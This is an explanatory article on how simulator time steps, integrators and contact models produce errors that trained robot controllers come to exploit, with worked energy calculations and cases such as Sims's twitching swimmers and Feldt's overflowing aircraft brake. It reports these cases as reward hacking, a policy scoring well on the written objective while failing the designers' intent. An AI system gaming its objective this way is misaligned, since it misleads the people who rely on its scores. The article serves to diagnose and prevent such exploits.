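# How simulator time steps and observation resolution shape reinforcement-learning policies, and how policies exploit simulation errors

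## What a simulator discretises and how a policy comes to depend on it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the reward. Controllers for robots and other physical systems are mostly trained in simulators, where a fall does no damage. A simulator uses the equations of mechanics but can rarely solve them exactly, so it advances time in short steps and approximates what happens within each one. The resulting errors are mostly small and systematic, meaning that the same situation produces the same error every time. A controller can therefore learn to exploit these errors, or come to depend on them without anyone noticing, because the training algorithm responds only to the reward, whether or not it came from an error.

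### States, actions and returns

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The *state* s of the pendulum consists of its angle θ, which is 0 when the rod points straight up, and its angular velocity ω. The *action* a is the torque of the motor. A differential equation connects them:

s' = f(s, a)

Here s' is the rate at which the state changes, and f is the function that mechanics supplies. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, write f out for a standard benchmark pendulum. With their constants (length and mass 1, gravity 10) it becomes

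θ' = ω
ω' = 15 sin θ + 3a

The torque must stay between −2 and 2, so the motor contributes at most 6 to the acceleration while gravity contributes up to 15. The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly from the hanging position and has to swing it back and forth first.

This pendulum ships with Gymnasium, a library of test tasks for reinforcement learning. Its documentation page, *Pendulum*, gives the reward at each step as −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001a²). The reward ranges from about −16.3 to zero, which it reaches when the rod is upright and still with the motor off. Each episode starts from a random angle and runs for 200 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training aims to maximise the average return across the possible starting states.

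A *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on an *observation*. The observation need not be the state itself; in this task it is the cosine and sine of the angle, together with the angular velocity. A *deterministic* policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A *stochastic* policy draws its action from a probability distribution, which is useful during training because it makes the controller try different actions. The simulator's influence is easiest to see with a deterministic policy. If the simulator is also deterministic, the starting state determines the whole episode, so if the return changes when the same policy runs from the same start in a different simulator, the change cannot be due to chance.

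### Physics step, control interval and resolution

The *physics step* h is the simulated time the engine advances in one update. In MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, one update computes the acceleration from the current state and control, then integrates over the configured time step. The *control interval* Δ is the simulated time between two decisions of the policy. An engine can take many physics steps within one control interval, holding the action constant.

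In small benchmarks, the physics step and the observation interval are usually equal. The Gym pendulum uses 0.05 s for both, so its 200 steps cover ten seconds. In the cart-pole swing-up task, a cart on a track has to swing a hinged pole upright and keep it there. Cyranka and colleagues use a version with both intervals set to 0.01 s. (The better-known CartPole-v1 is a different task that involves only balancing; Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?* gives its step as 0.02 s.) Because the two intervals are equal in Cyranka and colleagues' experiments, halving h also makes the controller decide twice as often, and their results reflect both changes.

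Robot simulations usually separate the physics time step from the interval between the policy's decisions. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train the Go2, a commercial quadruped, with a physics step of 5 ms and a decision every 20 ms. For a 3D-printed robot called Gorilla, they use a finer physics step at the same decision rate. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) also use that finer timing, for a 270 g quadruped whose lower legs weigh about a gram each. They write that at such a low mass, simulated motors that receive force commands begin to behave differently from those that receive position commands.

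| System | Physics step h | Control interval Δ | Physics steps per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym pendulum | 50 ms | 50 ms | 1 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 10 ms | 10 ms | 1 |
| Go2 quadruped | 5 ms | 20 ms | 4 |
| Gorilla | 2 ms | 20 ms | 10 |
| 270 g quadruped | 2 ms | 20 ms | 10 |

Changing h alone can matter a good deal. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) retrained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo with the physics step raised to 1/60 s, without changing the number of decisions per simulated second. The standard configuration splits each 0.015 s into five substeps, so the physics step grew from about 3 ms to about 17 ms. Joint acceleration, their measure of jerky motion, was nearly five times worse. They made only three training runs, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

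Observation resolution is separate from timing. A sensor rounds its reading, a camera has a finite number of pixels, and a navigation task may report only which grid cell the agent occupies. Coarse observations like these hide differences between states from the policy but don't make the simulated motion less accurate. However, some simulators, such as those for fluids, divide space into cells and solve their equations on the cells, so a coarse grid makes the motion itself inaccurate.

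Time stepping can also affect observations. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) found an example in Gymnasium's Reacher, a simulated two-link arm. Its observation takes the joint angles from the end of the physics step but the fingertip position from an internal stage of the same step. The mismatch is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, far too small to affect returns, but it had gone unnoticed in a widely used benchmark.

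### Integrators and their order

The *integrator* is the rule that computes the next state from the present one. *Explicit Euler* assumes that the rate of change at the start of the step holds throughout:

s_next = s + h·f(s, a)

For the pendulum this means

θ_next = θ + h·ω
ω_next = ω + h·(15 sin θ + 3a)

*Semi-implicit Euler*, also known as symplectic Euler, updates the velocity first and then moves the position with the new velocity:

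ω_next = ω + h·(15 sin θ + 3a)
θ_next = θ + h·ω_next

In code, explicit and semi-implicit Euler differ by little more than the order of two lines. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at θ = 0.1 with the motor off, and h = 0.05 s. After one step, explicit Euler leaves the angle at 0.1000, because it uses the old velocity, which is zero. Semi-implicit Euler moves it to 0.1037. The exact answer is 0.1019, so each method is wrong by about 0.0019, in opposite directions. A controller trained with explicit Euler therefore learns on a pendulum that falls slightly too late, and one trained with semi-implicit Euler learns on a pendulum that falls slightly too early.

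The cart-pole swing-up task uses explicit Euler, while the Gym pendulum and full physics engines use semi-implicit Euler. According to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, the DART engine updates velocities, corrects them for contacts and other constraints, and then updates positions.

*Fourth-order Runge–Kutta*, or RK4, samples the rate of change four times within the step and averages the samples:

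k₁ = f(s, a)
k₂ = f(s + (h/2)·k₁, a)
k₃ = f(s + (h/2)·k₂, a)
k₄ = f(s + h·k₃, a)
s_next = s + (h/6)·(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)

The extra accuracy requires more computation because the engine has to evaluate the entire dynamics several times per step (MuJoCo manual).

An integrator has *order of accuracy* p if its error over a fixed stretch of simulated time shrinks in proportion to hᵖ as h goes to zero. *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth, lists both Euler rules as first-order and RK4 as fourth-order. In the pendulum example, halving h cuts the error of a single Euler step to a quarter, but the simulator needs twice as many steps, so the total error only halves. With RK4, halving h cuts the total error by a factor of sixteen. Integrators of the same order can still behave differently. For example, explicit Euler steadily adds energy to a freely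 swinging pendulum, while semi-implicit Euler does not.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's audit measured RK4's energy drift in Gymnasium's Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. Acrobot's default step is 0.2 s, which is very long for RK4. Without motor torque or friction, its energy should stay constant, so any drift comes from the integrator. The relative drift was 3.55 × 10⁻³ at the default step, 4.19 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.05 s and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ at 0.01 s. Between 0.2 s and 0.01 s, the drift falls by a factor of about 234,000, whereas a pure fourth-power law predicts 20⁴ = 160,000. The two intermediate reductions fit less well (factors of 847 and 276, against predictions of 256 and 625) because fourth-order scaling applies in the limit of small steps, and 0.2 s is far from that limit for a double pendulum. At 0.2 s, the drift was large enough to hide a 30% error in one of the robot's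 physical parameters from their energy test.

### The simulation gap

Let J_h(π) be the average return of a policy π in a simulator with physics step h, and let J_0(π) be its average return when the state follows the exact solution of s' = f(s, a). The control interval, the observations and the reward are the same in both. The *simulation gap* of the policy is

G(π) = J_h(π) − J_0(π)

A positive gap means the simulator overestimates the policy's performance. For most systems nobody can compute J_0 exactly, so it has to be approximated using a simulator with a much smaller time step.

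When h and Δ change together, returns at different control intervals are comparable only after a correction for the length of the interval. Cyranka and colleagues report that the return of a neural network on the cart-pole task rose from 382.9 to 764.0 when they halved the step. The reward in this task never exceeds 1 per step, and the finer simulation adds up twice as many rewards in the same simulated time, so the return roughly doubled without the network becoming twice as good. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, avoid this by multiplying each reward by the length of the interval it covers, so that the return approximates an integral over time.

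Now let π_h be the policy with the highest return in the simulator, and π_0 the policy with the highest return under the exact equations. Then

J_h(π_h) ≥ J_h(π_0), because π_h is the best policy in the simulator
J_0(π_h) ≤ J_0(π_0), because π_0 is the best policy under the exact equations

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives G(π_h) ≥ G(π_0). The simulator therefore overestimates the return of the policy that scores best in it at least as much as it overestimates the return of the truly best policy. This holds even if the errors favour no policy on average, because optimisation selects whichever policies the errors happen to favour.

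The difference between the two gaps splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

G(π_h) − G(π_0) = [J_h(π_h) − J_h(π_0)] + [J_0(π_0) − J_0(π_h)]

The left bracket is the apparent improvement in the simulator, and the right bracket is the real loss, which can be much larger. Suppose π_0 returns −150 both in the simulator and under the exact equations, while π_h returns −120 in the simulator and −400 under the exact equations. Training selects π_h for an apparent gain of 30, although its real return is 250 lower. It would do so for any apparent gain, however small, regardless of the size of the real loss.

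The inequality compares two gaps without fixing their signs, so both can be negative in a simulator that makes the task harder than it should be. It also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest simulated return. If training stops at a policy whose simulated return is ε below the maximum, the guarantee weakens to G(π) ≥ G(π_0) − ε. More thorough optimisation makes ε smaller, which raises this lower bound on the policy's gap.

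Roboticists have suspected something similar since at least 2010, when, according to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues proposed that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator reproduces badly. The closest published theorem is in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where Muratore, Gienger and Peters consider a policy optimised on n simulators with randomly drawn parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. The best average return on those n simulators overestimates, in expectation, the best return achievable over the whole distribution, even when the parameter errors are unbiased. They call the excess the simulation optimization bias, and describe the optimiser as exploiting imperfections for a "virtual" improvement. (Their symbol G stands for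 a different quantity, the shortfall of a candidate policy from the best one.) The analogy with time steps is limited because random parameter errors tend to average out as n grows, while integration error remains if every simulator uses the same step and the same rule.

A policy can still be good despite a gap. If the discretisation adds the same amount to every policy's return, their ranking does not change, and π_h is also the best policy under the exact equations. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) builds on earlier proofs that a policy from an imperfect simulator can be optimal in reality under specific conditions on the model or the reward. A gap of zero does not guarantee success on a real robot, because J_0 refers to the exact solution of the modelled equations. If those equations contain the wrong friction coefficient, a smaller time step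 will not correct it.

### Exploitation, sensitivity and trouble with learning

Exploitation of the simulator is only sometimes the reason that results change with the time step, although people often say it is. *Exploitation* means that a policy earns reward from a simulation error and loses that reward when the error is gone, as a simulated walker would if it gained energy from the integrator's errors. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the objective as written without achieving what its designers wanted. A positive simulation gap is the first sign of exploitation. A gap well above those of other competent policies on the same task is better evidence, since a simulator may inflate every policy's reward.

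A policy can be *sensitive* to the time step without gaining anything from the simulator's errors. A controller may react so sharply that it is only just stable at one step and starts to oscillate at another. Cyranka and colleagues tested a short formula for controlling the pendulum that returned about as much as a neural network in the simulator it came from, so it had no visible advantage there, yet its return collapsed when they switched the integrator. This shows that the controller is fragile, but calling it an exploiter would require showing what it had gained.

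In other cases the physics is sound and there is no error to exploit, but the learning algorithm fails when the policy makes decisions too often. Many algorithms estimate the value of each possible action and choose the highest. If each action lasts only a moment, it hardly affects the return, so the estimated values lie too close together to rank. Tallec and colleagues proved that the differences shrink in proportion to the control interval, and found that two standard algorithms of this kind collapse at small intervals.

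It is hard to tell what caused the fivefold increase that Fu and colleagues found when they retrained a humanoid at a coarser time step. They attribute it to spikes in the contact forces, which the short substeps had smoothed out and the long step did not. But because they trained new policies at the coarse step, the increase could reflect rougher physics under much the same gait, a gait that had adapted to the rougher physics, or less successful training. Separating these explanations would require at least running the same policy at both steps.

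## Energy created by integration error

It is unclear whether the coarse step gave the retrained humanoid any errors to exploit. Energy errors are easier to identify because, in a system without motors or friction, any extra energy comes from the integrator. A few lines of algebra are enough to calculate the excess for simple systems.

### An oscillator under explicit Euler

Take a mass on a frictionless spring. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, so that it completes ω/2π cycles per second. Its acceleration is −ω²x, and its energy per unit mass is

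E = ½v² + ½ω²x²

The exact motion keeps E constant. One step of explicit Euler gives

x_next = x + h·v
v_next = v − h·ω²·x

Putting these values into the energy and multiplying out produces two cross terms, +hω²xv and −hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is

E_next = (1 + h²ω²)·E

Roussel (2019) does the same calculation in *Symplectic integration methods* for a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, where ω² = k/m. The energy gain can also be seen on a plot of ωx against v, where the exact motion follows a circle and a larger circle means more energy. Each explicit Euler step moves along the tangent and ends on a larger circle, so the energy grows with every step. A shorter step ends closer to the original circle but still outside it. The lecture notes *ODE integrators II* likewise show that explicit Euler is unstable at every step size for a pendulum making small swings.

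A stretch of simulated time T contains T/h steps, so the energy grows by

(1 + h²ω²)^(T/h) ≈ exp(hω²T)

when hω is small. For ω = 10 per second (about one and a half cycles per second) and T = 1 s, the factor is about 2.7 at h = 0.01 s and about 1.1 at h = 0.001 s. For ω = 20 per second and h = 0.01 s, it is about 50.

In the Gym pendulum, ω² is 15 near the hanging position and the time step is 0.05 s. If the simulator used explicit Euler instead of semi-implicit Euler, a one-degree swing would grow to almost 40 degrees within a ten-second episode, even with the motor off. The added energy would make it much easier to swing the rod up, which is the difficult part of the task because the motor is so weak.

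### Why fast, small movements profit

The exponent hω²T grows with the square of the frequency, so doubling an oscillation's frequency quadruples the exponent unless the time step is made four times shorter. The exponent does not depend on amplitude, so the energy of a tiny vibration multiplies as quickly as that of a wide swing at the same frequency. Energy grows faster in lighter body parts of the same stiffness because ω = √(k/m), which means a part with a quarter of the mass oscillates twice as fast.

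Real movements also lose energy to drag. Suppose drag slows the mass at a rate c, adding −c·v to its acceleration. The true energy then falls roughly as exp(−cT), whereas explicit Euler gives roughly

exp((hω² − c)·T)

The integration error therefore acts like a negative drag of strength hω². The movement loses energy too slowly at frequencies below √(c/h) and gains energy without a physical source at frequencies above it. With c = 4 per second and h = 0.01 s, the crossover is at ω = 20 per second.

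A fast vibration alone is not enough for a search process to exploit this surplus energy. The energy first appears in the vibrating part, while the reward may depend on how far the whole body travels, so the movement has to push harder in one direction than in the other. Something also has to remove the surplus before the numbers become too large for the program to handle. The search can approach such a movement gradually by following increases in the score, without any information about the integrator, because even below the crossover frequency a slightly faster movement meets slightly less drag than it should.

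### Sims's swimmers and Feldt's aircraft brake

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Sims co-authored, describes his attempt to evolve swimming. His simulator at first used a "simple Euler method", presumably the explicit one, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors when motion was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, gaining "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

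By 1994 Sims's simulator used a Runge–Kutta method that adjusted its time step according to its estimated error. After the patches, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving, none of which broke the laws of physics. The anecdote includes no speeds, step sizes or results from running the original twitching swimmers in the patched simulator. Still, the change from unrealistic speeds to plausible movement is what one would expect if the first swimmers gained energy from integration error. Evolved soft robots later also gained energy from a coarse time step, but through contact with the ground.

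Sims used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, scores each on a whole trial, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers with random changes. Reinforcement learning typically adjusts one policy, using the rewards from individual steps to work out which actions helped. The inequality G(π_h) ≥ G(π_0) also holds for Sims's creatures, because it requires only a set of candidates and a procedure that picks the one with the highest simulated score.

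The difference does affect which errors each method can exploit. Sims's search could change the bodies as well as the controllers, so it could produce light parts that were easy to twitch. A policy for a fixed robot can only use the parts the robot has, but it can still move them quickly. The quadruped policies described earlier make a decision every 20 ms, which is often enough to reverse a motor 50 times a second.

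Lehman and colleagues also describe a different kind of simulator error, which Robert Feldt encountered in 1997. He was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers, because the force calculation overflowed. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for that memory can roll over to zero. In an unsigned 16-bit integer, for instance, 65,535 plus one gives zero. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

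Like the twitching swimmers, Feldt's controllers scored well because of a simulator error, but a smaller time step need not remove it. A force overflows when it is too large for the number format that stores it, and neither the force nor the format has to change with h. As h shrinks, the simulation converges on motion in which no force acts on the aircraft when the brake pulls hardest. Someone who tested such a controller only by reducing h could see a high, stable score and wrongly conclude that the controller was sound. The remedy is a number format with a larger range, or a check that rejects forces outside the valid range.

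### What other integrators do to the energy

Semi-implicit Euler also changes the oscillator's energy from step to step, but the changes do not build up. Roussel shows that it exactly conserves a slightly different quantity. For the version that updates velocity first, that quantity is

C = ½v² + ½ω²x² − ½hω²xv

(Roussel updates the position first, which makes the last term positive.) The first two terms are the energy E, and the last term is never larger than hω/2 times E, so the energy stays between C/(1 + hω/2) and C/(1 − hω/2) for as long as the simulation runs. At h = 0.01 s and ω = 10 per second, its highest value is at most 11% above its lowest.

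The upper bound becomes infinite at hω = 2, which is the method's stability limit. Just past it, at hω = 2.1, the energy soon grows about 3.5-fold at every step. A controller can push a system over this limit even if the body is unchanged. A controller that pulls a joint towards a target position acts like a spring, and raising its gain (how hard it pulls for a given error) raises ω. According to DART's documentation, many gains that are stable at a step of 1/1000 s fail at 1/60 s. The longer step lowers the highest stable ω from 2,000 to 120 per second.

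RK4 makes the oscillator lose energy. Each step multiplies it by

1 − (hω)⁶/72 + (hω)⁸/576

which is below 1 until hω reaches about 2.8. The loss is negligible for slow movements and severe for fast ones: at hω = 0.1 it is about one part in 70 million per step, and at hω = 1.5 about 11%. Runge–Kutta solvers that adapt their step can lose energy too. In a demonstration in Physics 64's *Differential Equations*, one slowly drains an oscillator over about sixteen cycles, and tightening the error tolerance shrinks the loss without removing the downward trend.

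*Implicit Euler* evaluates the velocity and the force at the end of the step, so it must solve an equation for the new state. It divides the energy by the same factor that explicit Euler multiplies it by. The table compares the four methods after one simulated second at h = 0.01 s, with a starting energy of 1.

| Integrator | Energy at ω = 10 per second | Energy at ω = 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
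| Explicit Euler | 2.70 | 50.5 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | varies by a factor of at most 1.11 | varies by a factor of at most 1.22 |
| RK4 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The difference is just as visible in planetary orbits. The textbook chapter *Examples and Numerical Experiments* simulates the outer solar system for 200,000 days. With explicit Euler and ten-day steps, the planets gain energy and spiral outwards. Semi-implicit Euler keeps them in orbit even with 100-day steps.

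The motion can be wrong even when the energy stays bounded. At hω = 1.5, which is stable but close to the limit of 2, semi-implicit Euler makes the oscillator run 13% too fast. *Examples and Numerical Experiments* simulates a chain of masses joined by alternating soft and stiff springs at the same value of hω. The total energy stays bounded over very long times, but energy moves between the stiff springs in the wrong pattern. A policy that learned to push in time with such vibrations would learn the wrong timing.

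### Motors, damping and linkages

*Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2003) proves a similar guarantee for a close relative of semi-implicit Euler, the Störmer–Verlet method, whose energy error stays small over very long times. The proof applies to Hamiltonian systems, whose motion follows from a single energy function that stays constant. It does not cover a robot with motors and friction, because motors add energy and friction removes it, so there is no constant value for the simulated energy to stay close to.

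Integration error can make the work done by a motor differ from the kinetic energy a body gains. If the motor accelerates a body with initial velocity v at a constant rate a for one time step h, the body should travel h·v + ½h²a. Explicit Euler moves it h·v, and semi-implicit Euler moves it h·v + h²a. Because work is force times distance, the simulated motor does too little work for the speed the body gains under explicit Euler and too much under semi-implicit Euler. The size of the error depends on a, which the policy chooses. RK4 gives the exact distance for this push, but it is only approximate once the forces change during the step.

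Damping can even add energy. Suppose a part has no spring and only drag acts on it. Both explicit and semi-implicit Euler then give

v_next = (1 − h·c)·v

If h·c is greater than 2, the velocity changes sign at every step and grows, although real drag can only slow the part down. The same drag force gives a lighter part a larger c, so small parts are again the first to become unstable. With RK4, the velocity starts to grow at about h·c = 2.8. Calculating the drag from the new velocity gives v_next = v/(1 + h·c), so the velocity always shrinks. MuJoCo handles joint damping this way by default.

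Integration error can change a linkage's energy even without motors or friction. A robot's inertia changes with its pose, so the equations for its joints contain forces that depend on velocity. Hairer and colleagues explain that, to keep the energy guarantee in such a system, the integrator has to solve an equation for the new velocity. Physics engines that compute the force from the old velocity lose the guarantee. MuJoCo's documentation includes a complicated pendulum mechanism whose simulation quickly diverges under the engine's version of semi-implicit Euler. The mechanism loses energy under an integrator that also treats the velocity-dependent forces implicitly, while RK4 conserves its energy well.

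Integration error that removes energy can help a policy as much as error that adds it. If the reward penalises leftover motion, as the Gym pendulum's does, an integrator that damps fast vibrations removes some of the motion that the policy would otherwise have to remove. The policy could then bring a shaking arm to rest in that simulator but leave it shaking in a more accurate one.

### Remedies and what they cost

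Replacing explicit Euler with semi-implicit Euler is the remedy that needs the least computation, since both evaluate the forces once per step. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler because its developers consider the semi-implicit rule strictly better. RK4 needs four evaluations per step, but this can be worthwhile. For systems that conserve energy, MuJoCo's developers found RK4 more stable and more accurate than integrators that need less computation per step, even when those took steps a quarter as long to equalize the total computation. Where forces depend strongly on velocity, an integrator that treats them implicitly can be much more stable than RK4. The best choice therefore depends on the robot. Fully implicit Euler, for example, would stop the twitching, but a policy trained with it would also learn that vigorous swinging achieves little.

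Some engines use a special integration rule for motions that their general rule handles badly. For a body spinning freely in a vacuum, MuJoCo's recommended integrator uses a midpoint rule, which evaluates the motion at the average of the old and new velocities. This rule conserves the spin's energy exactly and adds at most about 1% to the computing time.

Shortening the step works with any of these integrators, but explicit Euler needs very short steps. To limit energy growth to 10% over one second at ω = 20 per second, it needs a step of about 0.00024 s, or roughly 4,200 steps per simulated second instead of 100. If the search then finds a movement twice as fast, the simulator needs about 17,000. Training can take millions of simulated seconds, so it is usually better to change the integrator first and then shorten the step as far as the remaining errors require.

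Extra damping can offset the energy added by integration error, but it doesn't remove the error. At h = 0.01 s, a drag of c = 4 per second cancels explicit Euler's energy gain at ω = 20 per second. At ω = 40 per second, the error acts like a negative drag of 16 per second, so the energy still grows rapidly. At ω = 2 per second, the error is almost zero, and the same drag stops the movement from oscillating. Damping that suppresses a fast exploit can therefore interfere with the slow swinging that a walking or swimming policy should learn.

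The Gym pendulum simulator limits the torque and also clips the angular velocity to between −8 and 8, as Cyranka and colleagues describe. The torque limit, which a real motor also has, restricts the energy that the policy can put in, but not the energy that an integrator adds, because the growth factor does not depend on the torque. The speed limit caps the kinetic energy, whatever its source. A pendulum that falls freely from upright reaches about 7.7 at the bottom, so the cap is just above the speed of an ordinary swing. A pendulum that exceeds the cap loses the excess speed at once, without any torque from the motor. A policy can learn to rely on this braking, which a real pendulum does not have.

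Patching one error may also just lead the search to exploit another. Lehman and colleagues describe a collaboration in which William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search first put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. After they patched the model, the search found another arrangement that scored extremely well but violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

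## Contacts that are detected too late

A simulator handles a swinging pendulum fairly well because the forces on it change gradually, but a contact force is zero until two bodies touch and can be very large a moment later. Bodies rarely touch exactly at an update, so the engine detects most contacts late, when the bodies already overlap, and has to push them apart. This can leave them with more energy than they had before the contact.

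### Overlap and tunnelling

In a typical engine, each update moves every body forward by a time step h, finds overlapping pairs, and calculates forces or velocity changes to separate them. Algoryx's *Creating stable simulations* explains that colliding bodies overlap to some degree because the engine checks for overlap after moving them. A foot that is just above the floor at one update and moving down at speed v can be as much as v·h below the surface at the next. At 2 m/s, that is 10 mm with a step of 5 ms and 33 mm with a step of 1/60 s.

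If a small body travels farther in one time step (v·h) than a wall is thick, it can be in front of the wall at one update and behind it at the next. The engine finds no overlap at either update, so it applies no force. Programmers call this *tunnelling*. With h = 4 ms, a wall 3 mm thick stops being a reliable barrier above 0.75 m/s, a moderate speed for a robot's hand. A wider body must travel the wall's thickness plus its own width in one step to pass without an overlap. A shorter jump may still get it through, because an engine that separates bodies along the shortest way out will push a body out on the far side if it is more than halfway through the wall.

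Tunnelling gives a body no extra energy, so a test of energy conservation would not detect it. A policy could still exploit it if the reward depended on reaching something behind a wall. It would only have to learn to hit the wall fast enough.

Algoryx advises choosing a time step h small enough that the distance two bodies move relative to each other in one step is much less than half the size of the smaller body. NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* suggests a larger contact offset, the distance at which the engine begins to treat two bodies as touching, so that the engine can react before they collide. An optional setting increases the offset further for fast bodies. Too large an offset slows the collision search.

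Bodies still overlap slightly even when the engine finds a contact in time. Engines usually compute contact forces by repeated approximation and stop after a fixed number of rounds. According to *DeVI* (2026), a paper on simulated hands, this cutoff causes the overlap, which is worse when many fingers touch an object within a single step.

### The energy of a late contact

The simplest contact model is a spring that pushes back with a force of k times the overlap depth. In the exact motion, a foot of mass m arrives at speed v, compresses the spring until it stops, and leaves at speed v. All the energy in the spring comes from the foot.

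In the simulation, the foot can arrive at a depth of v·h without having slowed down at all, because no force acted on it along the way. The spring is suddenly compressed, and nothing has paid for the compression. The extra energy is at most

½k(vh)²

and as a fraction of the foot's kinetic energy it is at most

½k(vh)² / ½mv² = kh²/m

The speed cancels, so a gentle touch gains the same fraction of energy as a hard impact. Since k/m is ω², that fraction is (hω)², the same as an oscillator gains in one step of explicit Euler. The error again grows with stiffer contacts, lighter parts and longer steps.

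If a 1 kg foot lands at 1 m/s on a contact with stiffness k = 10,000 N/m and the time step h is 5 ms, the foot can be 5 mm deep when the engine first detects the contact. At that depth it still has its 0.5 J of kinetic energy, and the contact spring holds another 0.125 J, an energy surplus of 25%. If the engine simulated the rest of the bounce exactly, the foot would leave at 1.12 m/s. Halving the time step cuts the surplus to about 6%. At the original time step, a foot with a quarter of the mass would have a 100% surplus and leave 41% faster than it arrived.

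The integrator determines how much of the surplus energy the foot keeps. Explicit Euler adds more energy at every later step of the contact, and the 1 kg foot can leave at 2.2 m/s. With semi-implicit Euler, the foot loses most of the surplus as it leaves. One bounce then raises its kinetic energy by at most 7% or lowers it by at most 6%, depending on when within a step it lands and lifts off. These gains and losses would roughly cancel over many bounces at random moments, but a policy's movements need not be randomly timed. Its decisions always begin at an update, so a movement it repeats exactly can land at a favourable moment every time.

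### Soft and hard contact

Robotics engines mostly use a more elaborate contact model than a plain spring. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation explains that a spring with a damper responds only to the position and velocity of the bodies and ignores the other forces on them, such as a motor pressing the foot down. Each step therefore introduces an error that the following steps have to correct, which makes the simulation unstable. MuJoCo includes these other forces when it computes the contact force.

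MuJoCo's contacts are still soft, meaning that the engine allows some overlap and removes it gradually. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which describes a simulator that follows the same convention, gives the target acceleration for an overlap φ that changes at the rate φ' as

a_ref = −b·φ' − k·φ

The constants b and k come from a chosen time constant, over which the overlap should shrink towards zero without overshooting. An overlap of depth d therefore shrinks at a speed of roughly d divided by the time constant. This speed hardly depends on h as long as h is much shorter than the time constant.

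PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, uses hard contact and tries to remove the entire overlap within one step. The exit speed is then roughly

d / h

NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies that overlap when the simulation creates them may "explode" for this reason. It adds that the same can happen if the time step suddenly becomes much shorter while a simulation is running. According to the formula, an overlap that was harmless at the old step then has to disappear in far less time.

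In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, an audit of robot benchmarks, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) pushed a simulated can 20 mm into the floor of a basket, with h = 4 ms. The can came out at 4.2 m/s in PhysX and 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo, whose default time constant is 20 ms. The two rough formulas predict 5 m/s and 1 m/s, respectively.

A shorter time step helps with hard contact when the overlap comes from late detection, but it can make things worse when the engine reports an overlap that does not exist. With a time step h, a body arriving at speed v overlaps by at most v·h before the engine detects the contact. Correcting that overlap in one step pushes the body out at no more than v·h/h = v, the speed at which it arrived, and a shorter step makes the overlap smaller. The audit found that PhysX reported false overlaps for cans near thin basket walls, typically about 21.5 mm deep. If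 that depth stays the same when h changes, a shorter step pushes the body out faster.

| Physics step h | Overlap from late detection at 1 m/s | Exit speed after late detection | Exit speed from a false 20 mm overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | up to 8 mm | up to 1 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 4 ms | up to 4 mm | up to 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 1 ms | up to 1 mm | up to 1 m/s | 20 m/s |

Changing the time step from 4 ms to 1 ms multiplies the energy from the false overlap by sixteen. The values in the third column are also a problem. A sandbag dropped on the floor should stay there, so a simulated one that bounces back at close to its landing speed is wrong at every step size in the table.

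NVIDIA's remedy is to cap the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies. This spreads the correction over several steps, much as soft contact does, but the bodies overlap for longer.

One drawback of soft contact is that bodies sink into the ground under load. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, mentions a drop test of the humanoid Atlas in which MuJoCo let the robot overlap the floor by tens of millimetres. Dojo, an engine with hard contact, kept it above the floor. The softness can still depend on the physics step, because MuJoCo does not accept a contact time constant shorter than two steps, as Zhou and colleagues note. At a step of 1/60 s, the shortest permitted value is 33 ms, so the default of 20 ms is unavailable. If the humanoid that Fu and colleagues retrained at that step used the default contact settings, it had softer ground as well as a coarser integrator.

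### How engines compare as the step grows

The clearest measurements of how contact error varies with step size are still those in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), in which Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX on the same models. They ran each engine at a step of 1/64 ms to obtain a reference motion, then repeatedly doubled the step up to 32 ms and measured how far the bodies diverged from the reference. They restarted from the reference at short intervals because once two simulations of a chaotic system have diverged, further divergence may be physically correct.

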